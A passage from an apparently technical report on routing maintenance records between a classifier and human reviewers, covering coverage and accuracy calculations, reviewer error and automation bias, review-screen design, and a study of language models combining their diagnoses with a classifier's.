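A high k also excludes rare tags from automatic tagging. If a tag has only five training records, ten neighbours can never all share it, so every new record with that tag goes to a person. This is a sensible precaution, but it would reduce coverage in an archive with hundreds of rare tags.

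The rule is weaker on unfamiliar records. Virani and colleagues point out that a search for the k nearest neighbours always finds k of them, even for a record unlike anything in the training data. If those neighbours happen to agree with the prediction, the system accepts it. A record about one of the 446 excluded systems could therefore get one of the eight tags and the status "I know".

The 2019 paper also describes a version that searches within a fixed distance. An unfamiliar record then has no neighbours and goes to a person. The distance needs tuning, because if it is very small, nearly every record lacks neighbours, and if it is very large, nearly every record has neighbours that disagree.

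### What the classifier decided alone

Fine-tuning improved both the classifier and the routing. The fine-tuned results below use k = 3, and the last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all records | 80% | 94% |
| Coverage | 51% | 83% |
| Accuracy on records decided alone | 97% | 98% |
| Classifier's accuracy on deferred records | about 62% | about 75% |
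| Wrong tags accepted per 1,000 records | 15 | 17 |

The rule separated easy records from hard ones well. Without fine-tuning, the deferred 49% of records contained over 90% of the classifier's errors. When the classifier was fine-tuned, the deferred 17% contained about 70% of its errors.

Both versions leave about the same number of errors unreviewed, but fine-tuning cuts reviews from 490 to 170 per 1,000 records. A team with too few reviewers may therefore gain more from a better classifier than from a different threshold.

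### The hours involved

For one aviation use case, Iyer and colleagues cite an estimate of over 1,000 records a day for a fleet of 300 aircraft. People tag these records with about 90% accuracy, and the paper attributes the errors to fatigue and too much information. Correcting 10,000 records can take one engineer up to 15 days. At 15 days, the engineer corrects about 670 records per eight-hour day, or one every 43 seconds. At the hourly cost of 60 used earlier, each record costs 0.72 to correct, compared with 3.50 to label a wind-farm work order.

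The correction figure for 10,000 records could mean the time to correct 10,000 wrong tags, or the time an engineer needs to read 10,000 records and find the 1,000 with wrong tags. At 1,000 records a day and 90% accuracy, the fleet accumulates 36,500 wrong tags a year. Correcting them would take about 55 working days under the first meaning and about 550 under the second, which is more than two full-time jobs. The higher figure seems more realistic for an ordinary archive, where nobody knows in advance which tags are wrong.

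The paper doesn't report how long it takes to tag a record initially. If it also takes 43 seconds, tagging 1,000 records a day would take about 12 hours. Coverage of 51% would save about 6 of those hours, and 83% would save about 10. These savings assume that the classifier does as well on all 454 tags as on the eight most common. If it could handle only those eight, and something else separated out the remaining records, it would save about 2.4 hours at 51% coverage or 4 hours at 83%.

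### The claimed gain over manual tagging

No reviewers took part in the experiment. To estimate joint accuracy, Iyer and colleagues assumed that people would tag 90% of the deferred records correctly. For the version without fine-tuning, this gives:

0.51 × 0.97 + 0.49 × 0.90 = 0.936

The paper rounds this to "almost 94%", which would be nearly four points better than manual tagging.

The second 0.90 may be too high. It is people's average accuracy on all records, but the deferred half is harder, at least for the classifier. If people find the same records hard, they will score below 90% on them and above 90% on the rest. For example, if they score 80% on the deferred half, they must score 99.6% on the easy half to average 90% overall (0.51 × 0.996 + 0.49 × 0.80 = 0.90). The mixed system's accuracy is then only 0.51 × 0.97 + 0.49 × 0.80 = 0.887, which is lower than the 0.90 people achieve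 by tagging every record themselves.

| People's accuracy on deferred records | People's accuracy on the other records | Joint accuracy of the mixed system | Change from manual tagging (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 93.6% | +3.6 points |
| 85% | 94.8% | 91.1% | +1.1 points |
| 80% | 99.6% | 88.7% | −1.3 points |

People tag the deferred records under both arrangements, so their accuracy on those records cancels out of the comparison. What remains is:

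gain over manual tagging = coverage × (classifier's accuracy on accepted records − people's accuracy on the same records)

In the top row this is 0.51 × (0.97 − 0.90), or 3.6 points, and in the bottom row it is 0.51 × (0.97 − 0.996), or −1.3 points. To predict whether the system will be more accurate than manual tagging, a manager therefore needs to measure how accurately people tag the easy records that the system takes over. The system is less accurate overall if people are more than 97% accurate on those records, which corresponds to less than about 83% accuracy on the deferred half.

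Even if people never made a mistake on the easy records, joint accuracy would fall by only 0.51 × 0.03, or 1.5 points. Many organisations would accept that to halve the tagging work, as long as the wrong tags are not concentrated in a system that matters for safety.

The formula assumes that people tag the deferred records as accurately as they did before. Iyer and colleagues suggest that a lighter workload would make them more accurate, though they call this a hypothesis and base it on experience in radiology. In the 80% case, an improvement to 83% would be enough to break even. But spending a whole day on difficult records might tire people more.

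The case for the fine-tuned classifier is much stronger. It accepts 83% of records at 98% accuracy and defers the other 17% to reviewers, who would have to get about half of those wrong for the combined result to be worse than manual tagging. The more useful comparison is with the classifier alone, which is 94% accurate. Reviewers who are 90% accurate on the deferred records would raise joint accuracy to 96.6%, and reviewers who are 80% accurate would raise it to 94.9%. At about 75%, review would not improve on the classifier alone.

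### Accuracy measured against imperfect tags

The 97% figure is the rate at which the classifier agreed with the tags that staff had given the records. The calculations so far have treated it as the classifier's true accuracy, but Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that some of those tags are wrong.

This limits the possible gain more than the paper suggests. Suppose the archived tags are typical of the manual tagging the system would replace. On accepted records, the classifier's tags matched the staff's 97% of the time, so it could have corrected at most 3% of their tags and made at most 3% wrong. Across all records, joint accuracy can differ from manual accuracy by at most 0.51 × 3 = 1.5 points in either direction. For the fine-tuned version, the limit is 0.83 × 2, or about 1.7 points.

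If the staff were right on 90% of the accepted records, for example, the classifier was right on between 87% and 93%. For the claimed gain of 3.6 points, it would have to be right on 97%. That would be possible only if the archived tags were more accurate than everyday tagging, perhaps because engineers had already corrected many of them. Otherwise, the system's main benefit is the time it saves.

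Some of the 3% may well be corrections. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) studied repair records for a cockpit display made by GE Aerospace. Their classifier predicted which assemblies technicians had replaced, and the labels came from parts transactions. Maintenance engineers examined 168 technician reports for which the prediction and the label differed. They judged the text inconsistent with the label in 126 cases, the classifier wrong in 35, and the fault outside the available classes in 7.

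These numbers probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the engineers could see its prediction when they judged each case. They also examined only records where the classifier and the label disagreed, so they could not find records where both were wrong. A later section covers ways to find such records.

### Later studies of similar tasks

In the same study, the classifier's performance depended heavily on the stage of the job at which the text was written. On 1,159 test cases, its macro F1 was 0.33 with the customer's description of the fault, 0.78 with the technician's report after diagnosis, and 0.91 with the description of the repair. No modelling choice changed the score by more than 0.09. The records that Iyer and colleagues describe cover both the problem and the repair, so their results apply to filing finished jobs and are a poor guide to tagging a pilot's complaint before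 anyone has looked at the aircraft.

Manual accuracy also varies between organisations. In *From description to code*, Anand and Keefer (2022) used over a million records from the US Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft. Experts estimated that only 60% of the coded fields in these records were right. Across five fields, the model's first guess matched the code on record in 76% of cases, and one of its top four guesses matched in 93%. If the test used the codes that staff had entered, and only 60% of those were right, the model must have repeated a wrong code in at least 16% of cases.

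The C-17 archive contained 2,203 codes for the part of the aircraft, far more than the eight tags in the GE experiment. Anand and Keefer report that accuracy on these codes rose from about 70% to 89% when they removed codes with few examples. Their final results for them are 72% for the first guess and 90% for the top four, so part of the rise may come from counting four guesses instead of one.

Accuracy can be much lower on records newer than the training data. Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance*, trained a simple text classifier on older reports to the US Federal Aviation Administration and tested it on the most recent ones. Its top-ranked system code was correct for 50.9% of reports, and the correct code was among its top three for 68.3%. Performance also tended to fall at maintenance stations that had supplied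 no training data. The small dataset of 4,430 reports probably explains part of the gap between the 51% here and the 94% in the GE experiment.

Another part may come from how the GE researchers split their records. They did it at random within each tag, so near-copies of a record could appear in both the training and the test data. Ihshaish and colleagues found that about a third of the repair descriptions in their archive had the same text as another record. A nearest-neighbour rule does especially well on copies, and records from a new aircraft type or station would include fewer of them.

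Language models now tag aircraft maintenance records. According to Aviation Week's *Southwest Embraces AI For Improved Maintenance Operations*, the reliability team at Southwest Airlines runs an automatic coder once a day and has used it on more than six years of records from hundreds of Boeing 737s. The airline wanted an accuracy of at least 95%. In a 2025 article for Aircraft IT MRO, the supplier, AIXI, claims to have reached that figure. It adds that the airline became interested partly because its main manual coder planned to retire. When such a coder retires, an airline may lose the person best able to check the automatic coder's results.

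No published study appears to have measured how accurately people tag the aircraft records that a classifier defers to them, or the ones it would tag in their place. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (2025) reports a trial with ten licensed technicians, but they searched for repair procedures and did not tag records.

A maintenance organisation could use its own archive to measure the accuracy of everyday tagging on easy records, meaning those the classifier would accept. Two experienced engineers could agree on the right tag for 400 of these records without seeing the existing tags, then count how many existing tags were wrong. Forty wrong tags would mean an accuracy of 90%, which leaves room for improvement. Two would mean 99.5%, and the classifier would then save time but make the archive slightly less accurate.

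## How reviewers err and how to design their task

The value of review depends on how often reviewers are right. The GE researchers had to assume that reviewers of the aircraft records were right 90% of the time, because few maintenance studies compare people's labels with labels known to be correct. Most measure how much people agree with each other.

### How accurate people are

Hastings, Sexton and colleagues (2019), in *Agreement Behavior of Isolated Annotators for Maintenance Work-Order Data Mining*, asked six experts, each working alone, to label words from excavator repair records. The experts used Nestor, the tagging tool from the wind-farm comparison, which presents the most important words first. For each word, they chose a standard form, such as "replace" for "repalce", and a class (item, problem, solution or unknown). Each expert labelled between 175 and 357 words in about 30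 minutes.

Hastings and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than by chance. The experts reached 0.85 on standard forms and 0.66 on classes. If chance alone would make two experts agree on 40% of the words, a kappa of 0.66 would mean they agreed on about 80%. Fleiss counted anything from 0.4 to 0.7 as good, but other researchers want at least 0.7.

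The class "unknown" caused the most disagreement. Some experts used it for abbreviations such as "rh", which others read as "right hand". They also differed on how specific to be, such as whether "hose" and "line" should share a standard form. Agreement rose after two of the six experts had finished, so part of the disagreement came from individual habits or experience.

Hastings and colleagues conclude that users can be reasonably confident in the tags of a single expert. Kappa isn't full support for that, because it measures agreement, and experts who share a mistaken belief will agree on the wrong tag. The method also applies each word's tag to every record that contains the word, so one mistake can affect many records.

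A better test uses items whose true state the researchers know. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015), 82 professional inspectors checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones. Using those error rates in the cost model for bearings would halve the maximum value of a review. Inspecting small metal parts is a different skill from reading work orders, but the result suggests that 90% is optimistic for a difficult task.

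#### Errors in choosing a code

People who tag records also make mistakes with the software and its list of codes. *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders* (Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage, 2019) divides the job of filling in a work order into steps and identifies nine errors. The percentages in the table are generic estimates from a method for analysing human error.

| Error | What makes it more likely | Generic probability |
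|---|---|---|
| Missing a symptom | Poor contact with the operator, parts that are hard to see | 0.3% |
| Forgetting a symptom | A long gap between the job and the report | 1% |
| Not knowing how the system works | Too little training, no standard procedure | 20% |
| Meeting an unfamiliar fault | Too little experience | 3% |
| Misidentifying the type of job | Lack of time or experience | 20% |
| Misunderstanding what the software needs | Poor communication with management | 1% |
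| Finding no suitable code | An outdated list, or gaps in technical knowledge | 3% |
| Choosing the wrong code | Too little training, a confusing screen | 0.05% |
| Giving up the search | Lack of time, a list that is hard to search | 0.3% |

These percentages come from expert estimates that Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, not from measurements of maintenance technicians, and he has since called the method obsolete. The 0.05% estimate for choosing the wrong code is hard to reconcile with the C-17 archive, where experts thought that only 60% of the coded fields were right. The list is more useful as a checklist of possible errors than for predicting how often they will occur.

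A reviewer who has only the text can't correct the first two errors, because the missing symptom is not in the record. The last four can also affect the reviewer, who has to choose from the same codes. Sexton and colleagues report that long drop-down lists lead users to choose "miscellaneous" and explain in free text. A reviewer who does the same spends time on the record without producing a usable label.

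Even simple fields contain errors. In *Studies to Predict Maintenance Time Duration and Important Factors*, Navinchandran, Sharp and colleagues (2019) examined 47,798 work orders from a car manufacturer. They found 4,914 with missing or badly formatted times and another 843 that ended before they started. Together these make up 12% of the records, and they include only the errors that software can detect from the records alone.

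### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. One of the clearest experiments comes from radiology, where the work resembles inspecting photographs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

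| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group accepted or was misled by the wrong suggestion more than half the time.

Bias of this kind does the most harm in a queue of doubtful cases, because the classifier is wrong so often there. Suppose a reviewer labels 90% of records correctly without suggestions, 97% when the suggestion is right and 50% when it is wrong. If 95% of suggestions are right, they raise the reviewer's accuracy to about 95%. If only 75% are right, as with the fine-tuned GE classifier on the records it deferred, they lower it to 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.50, or about 85%. With these invented reviewer accuracies, suggestions help only if more than about 85% of them are right.

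### Rejecting alarms after too many false ones

People who have seen many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students responded at a rate close to the share of alarms that were real.

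That strategy would work poorly in maintenance. Suppose that 20 of 100 vibration alarms are informative, the upper end of the range that Löwenmark and colleagues give. An analyst who opened 20 alarms at random would find about four of the informative ones. Real analysts don't choose at random, since they have more information than the students did: they know the machines and can see how far a reading has crossed its limit.

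Evidence from real control rooms is more reassuring. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings of possible aircraft conflicts at five US centres. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored real conflicts or reacted more slowly. Controllers often corrected an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. Distrust could do more damage in maintenance, because an analyst may need 40 minutes to check a bearing, while a controller can check an alert against the radar picture in seconds.

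Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*, from October 2026, reports that aviation repair companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Boeing says it has worked with customers to change the logic and frequency of its aircraft health alerts to reduce clutter, but it gives no measure of the effect. It also says an alert's effectiveness is hard to define because the industry has no standard for the life cycle of a predictive alert and the parties involved may want different things from it.

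A plant can measure how often each type of alarm signals a real fault by recording what the technician found after each one, and can show the analyst the recent share for that type. If 3% of one sensor's alarms are real and 40% of another's are, the analyst has a reason to distrust the first sensor without distrusting the second. Raising the first sensor's threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the plant would miss some faults.

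### Missing rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is probably because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and more readily answer "nothing there".

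Some of these misses are slips, in which a person answers too fast and notices a moment later. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, showed that this remedy fails with some harder images. A review screen should have a button to reopen the previous case, since it takes very little work to add, but the button won't solve the problem alone.

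Another remedy is to mix in cases with known faults. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) interrupted a long run of images that mostly had no target with short bursts in which targets were common and participants got feedback on their answers. Afterwards, participants found more of the rare targets. This method also raises false alarms, and reviewers have to spend time on the extra cases. A maintenance team that uses it needs to keep the test cases out of its archive, where they would distort the failure rates.

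Selective review reduces this problem for the cases that reach a person. In the earlier example, nine of the 50 bearings labelled faulty (18%) are actually faulty. Only one of the other 950 is, which makes faults in that group ten times rarer than the rarest target in the baggage experiment. A person checking those bearings could easily miss the faulty one, even when looking straight at its signal.

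### Tiring during a long queue

Attention can decline within half an hour. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Hastings and colleagues limited their labelling sessions to about 30 minutes because of research like this.

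The decline may be smaller when people set their own pace. In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that reversed the batch order for one reader, so that the two would tire at different points. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. Even with nearly 1.2 million women in the trial, this difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Either the readers did not tire much or changing the order does little to offset tiredness.

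Neither experiment resembles a day of 150 reviews at three minutes each, which is seven and a half hours of concentrated work. A team can check for fatigue by giving reviewers some of the same known cases early and late in the day. If accuracy falls, the easiest change is to put the cases where errors would be most expensive at the start of each session. But reviewers soon notice this order, which may also make them pay less attention to the later cases.

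### How selective routing changes the work

Once a classifier takes the easy records, reviewers see only the hard ones, so their average time per record rises. Suppose people tag an easy aircraft record in 30 seconds and need 43 seconds on average for all records. The 49% that the first GE classifier deferred would then take about 57 seconds each. At 1,000 records a day, the classifier would save about 4 hours of tagging, compared with the 6 hours calculated earlier by assuming that all records take equally long. To predict the time saved, a manager should time people on the easy records, because the classifier removes those.

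Reviewers also lose practice on ordinary cases. The nearest evidence again comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for finding growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the system, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

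Maintenance analysts judge a doubtful signal by comparing it with their memory of normal ones, so an analyst who sees only borderline bearings may gradually come to treat a slightly worn one as normal. Losing practice affects new staff more, because they used to learn from easy cases. Sending each reviewer some randomly chosen accepted cases would keep up their practice, and the same cases can serve as an audit sample.

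The reviewer also knows that the system had low confidence in its classification, or at least that it selected the case for a reason. This can encourage a careful look, but it can also lead the reviewer to expect a fault in every case and raise more false alarms.

### People and AI together

A person and a classifier working together may not outperform the better of the two working alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

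The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better in that experiment. The difference in Hedges' g (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results) was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss was modest but unlikely to be chance. There were losses on tasks that involved a decision, such as classification, while results were better on tasks that involved creating something.

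The outcome depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People too often overruled the AI when it was right. In another, on photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task also seem to be better at judging when to take advice on it.

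These averages don't apply directly to selective review. In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision on every case. Only three divided the task between people and AI in advance. The result is most relevant to cases that a classifier defers with a suggested label. It fits Yu and colleagues' rule that the reviewer must be more accurate than the classifier on those cases.

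### Designing the review

#### Judging before or after seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the classifier's answer can't copy it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They also liked the systems less, and the designs that reduced these errors most were the least popular.

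Deciding before seeing the machine's answer makes reviewers more likely to stick to their own, even when the machine is right. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not its advice was accurate. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

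For deferred maintenance cases, it is probably better for reviewers to decide before seeing the classifier's suggestion, because the suggestions are least reliable there. Deciding first also gives a team an answer from both the reviewer and the classifier on the same case, which it needs to compare the two. The second step need only appear when the answers differ, so it adds little time to the other cases.

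#### Explanations

An explanation shows the reviewer what led to a label, for example by highlighting words in a record or areas of a photograph. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people who are about as accurate as the AI. Participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered law-school admission test questions. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw reasons for the answer.

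People with AI help could do better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the gain, and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no clear effect of explanations across 106 experiments.

In five later studies with 731 people, an AI proposed a way through a maze (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. By contrast, a highlighted word in a beer review saves little effort, because the reader still has to read the review.

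The best industrial evidence fits this account. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), factory workers checked photographs of electronic products for defects, making 9,600 judgements in total. One group saw only the AI's quality score. The other also saw a heatmap marking the areas of the photograph that led to the score, which a worker can check at a glance. Average accuracy, with defective and good products weighted equally, was 7.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps.

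Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, have built heatmaps into an inspection tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool replaces a process in which inspectors looked at images in one program and typed their decisions into a spreadsheet. It proposes an outline of each possible defect, which the inspector accepts, rejects or adjusts. It also stores earlier decisions, so trainees can compare their own with those of experts.

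Researchers still need to test whether heatmaps make inspectors more accurate. The metal parts are shiny, so a heatmap can mark a reflection instead of a scratch. In a test of 19 detection models on all the included parts together, the best F1 score on defective parts was 0.68, so an inspector will see many misleading marks.

Sensor data is harder to explain than a photograph. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues write in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) that researchers and practitioners have not agreed on which explanations are relevant. Locating the faulty part, judging how urgent it is, choosing a repair and finding the cause may each need a different explanation. For a bearing, a useful explanation would mark the peak at the frequency where an outer ring fault should appear, because an analyst can check that peak directly, while a list of the 20 most influential inputs would mostly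 give the analyst more to read.

#### A short list of candidates

A short list saves the reviewer from searching hundreds of codes and shows that the classification is uncertain. When a finished engine fails its final test at Daimler Truck, engineers look for the faulty component. Hirsch, Reimann and Mitschang (2020), in *Exploiting Domain Knowledge to address Multi-Class Imbalance and a Heterogeneous Feature Space*, report that even experienced engineers need four attempts on average. Operators replace the suspected part and retest the engine each time, so an average of three replacements are wasted. A good ranked list could prevent some of these.

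The list can't just contain the most common faults, because the five most frequent of the 84 possible components in the Daimler data accounted for only 29% of the failures. It should also leave out components that the machine doesn't have. A classifier trained on all engines might suggest cylinder 6 for an engine with four cylinders, and Hirsch and colleagues argue that such useless suggestions make engineers less willing to accept the system.

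The length of the list also matters. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed-length lists with conformal sets, which are short when the model's confidence is high and longer when it is low. People were more accurate with the conformal sets, even though both types contained the right answer equally often.

If the right code is missing from the shortlist, the reviewer will probably choose the nearest wrong one. The C-17 model's top four codes for the aircraft part omitted the recorded code in 10% of cases. A review screen should therefore make the full list easy to open. Showing the shortlist in alphabetical order, without scores, might also make reviewers less likely to just take the first code.

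#### Similar past cases

Iyer and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the training records nearest to a deferred case. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested a similar idea with photographs in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, asking people to decide whether an AI's label was right. Heatmaps were no more effective than similar training images, and with closely related dog breeds, people and the AI together did worse with heatmaps than the AI did alone.

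Past maintenance records are less trustworthy than those images, because their labels may be wrong. If each label has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that three neighbouring records are all labelled correctly is only 73%. Records that somebody confirmed by opening the machine are more useful, even if they resemble the case a little less. Where the neighbours have different labels, the screen should show an example of each so the reviewer can compare them.

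#### Time allowed

People rely more on the first answer they see when they are short of time. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had people predict students' grades with an AI's help and varied the time available. More time helped people move away from wrong suggestions. The researchers then gave participants more time for the predictions where the AI was least confident and explained this to them, which improved results when the AI was both unsure and wrong.

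Daily targets are therefore risky in a selective system, especially if the manager bases them on days when reviewers also handled easy cases. A target based on 43 seconds per aircraft record would be too strict for a queue that takes 57. Lack of time also makes technicians more likely to give up searching for a code, according to Sexton and colleagues. A team short of time would probably do better to review fewer cases than to rush them all.

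#### A second independent reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each label 90% of two-class cases correctly and their errors are independent. They agree on the right label in 81% of cases and on the wrong one in 1%, and they disagree in the other 18%. If a third person with the same accuracy settles the disagreements, the final accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.90, or 97.2%, and each case takes 2.18 reviews on average.

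Reviewers' errors are seldom independent, because the same ambiguous records tend to mislead all of them. In the extreme case, where two reviewers fail on the same 10% of records, they always agree and the second catches none of the first's errors. In See's experiment, using inspectors' own confidence to decide which parts needed further inspection was neither an effective nor an efficient way to raise accuracy.

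A second inspection also involves a trade-off between missing defects and rejecting good parts. If two inspectors make errors independently at See's average rates, rejecting a part when either inspector rejects it would catch about 98% of defects but scrap 58% of good parts. Rejecting it only when both do would catch 72% of defects and scrap 12% of good parts.

The second reviewer should not see the first one's answer. Hastings and colleagues suggest showing annotators how others have tagged a word, to help them agree. That makes sense when they need a shared vocabulary, such as choosing between "hose" and "line". But when reviewers are deciding whether a bearing is faulty, it would raise agreement partly because the second would copy the first. The rules for some safety-critical work require a second inspection whatever its expected benefit.

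#### An option to say "cannot tell"

Without such an option, a reviewer has to guess when the evidence is insufficient. If 20 of 100 deferred records don't contain enough information to choose between two codes, guessing produces about ten wrong labels. These look more reliable than the classifier's labels because a person has checked them.

People can overuse the option, as they do with "miscellaneous", and they disagree about when it applies, as the class "unknown" showed.

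When reviewers can answer "cannot tell", asking them for a reason makes that answer more useful. A manager can then question the technician if the record doesn't mention the part, change the list of codes if none fits, or request another measurement if the signal is ambiguous. The manager can also compare how often different reviewers answer "cannot tell" on similar cases. No experiment in maintenance appears to have measured how much this option improves the final labels.

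#### Access to the machine

Looking at the same screen for longer won't help a reviewer interpret an ambiguous reading or fill in an incomplete record. The classifier in the cockpit-display study did much better once it had the technician's diagnosis, and a human reviewer who saw only the customer's complaint would also lack the information in that diagnosis.

Visiting the machine costs more than deciding from the screen, so visits should be kept for cases where the expected cost of errors is highest. For the fallible reviewer in the bearing example, that cost is 25 + 475p, where p is the probability of a fault. Suppose a visit with a handheld sensor costs an extra 60 and halves both error rates. It saves 12.5 + 237.5p, which is more than 60 only if p is above 20%. The analyst could decide cases below 20% from the screen and request a visit for those above it, up to the point where replacing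 the bearing immediately is cheaper.

Phoning the technician who wrote the record may supply the missing fact for much less. The reviewer has to call soon, because Sexton and colleagues list the time between the job and the report as a cause of forgotten symptoms. The review screen should therefore show who did the work and when, and put records with missing details ahead of those that will be just as easy to judge later.

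## Adding a language model between the classifier and the reviewer

Maintenance teams often keep the information that would settle a doubtful case in separate systems for the classifier's output, the sensor history and the technician's notes. A language model can read a text summary of all three, so some engineers propose placing one between the classifier and the reviewer to settle some of the doubtful cases and pass the rest to a person.

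The language model costs little to run, but its errors can cost much more. Malyi and colleagues paid $368.86 to label 16,316 wind-turbine records, about two cents a record. Suppose a classifier flags 150 cases a day for review, and a language model settles 60 of them. If the model is wrong on 15% of those 60 and the reviewers would have been wrong on 10%, the team saves 60 reviews a day but makes three more errors. At the bearing costs used earlier, three more missed faults would cost as much as 300 reviews, and three more false alarms as much as 30.

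### A test on simulated plant runs

In the preprint *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (October 2026), Kim tested how well seven current language models combine their own diagnosis with a classifier's. The main test used 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant, 25 normal and 25 with each of five faults. Kim fixed the protocol before evaluating any model on these runs. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on 300 other runs.

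Each language model received a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and a description of the six possible answers. Kim called it three times for each run:

1. The first call asked for a diagnosis from the summary alone.
2. The second repeated the same request, to measure how often the answer changes without any new information.
3. The third added the classifier's diagnosis.

The model had to choose an answer for every run and could not pass any to a person. The experiment therefore tests how well a language model decides cases, but not how well it selects cases for review.

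| Source of the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.67% |
| Language model with the classifier's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Classifier alone | 83.33% |
| The right source, whenever either is right | 92.76% |

Adding the classifier's diagnosis raised the language models' accuracy by 12.8 points, but the combination was still 5.9 points less accurate than the classifier alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.0). An engineer who compared the combination only with the language models would have concluded that it improved accuracy. The last row is an upper limit, unreachable in practice because always picking the right source requires knowing the true answer.

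The paper has a single author, and its analysis code is not yet public. Kim also chose the classifier partly because it made enough errors to study. Each candidate had to make at least 15 errors on 150 development runs, and Kim chose logistic regression over a random forest because it left more cases where only the language models were right. A classifier chosen for accuracy alone might leave fewer errors for a language model to correct. The choice does not explain the main result, though, because the combination was also 5.7 points worse than the random forest.

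### Corrections the models did not use

Seven language models with 150 runs each gave 1,050 diagnoses. In 295 of these, the classifier was right and the language model on its own was wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 (47%). In another 99, the language model on its own was right and the classifier was wrong, and the final answer was wrong in 15 (15%).

The models differed widely. The accuracies in the second column follow from Kim's counts.

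| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the classifier's diagnosis | Corrections used | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
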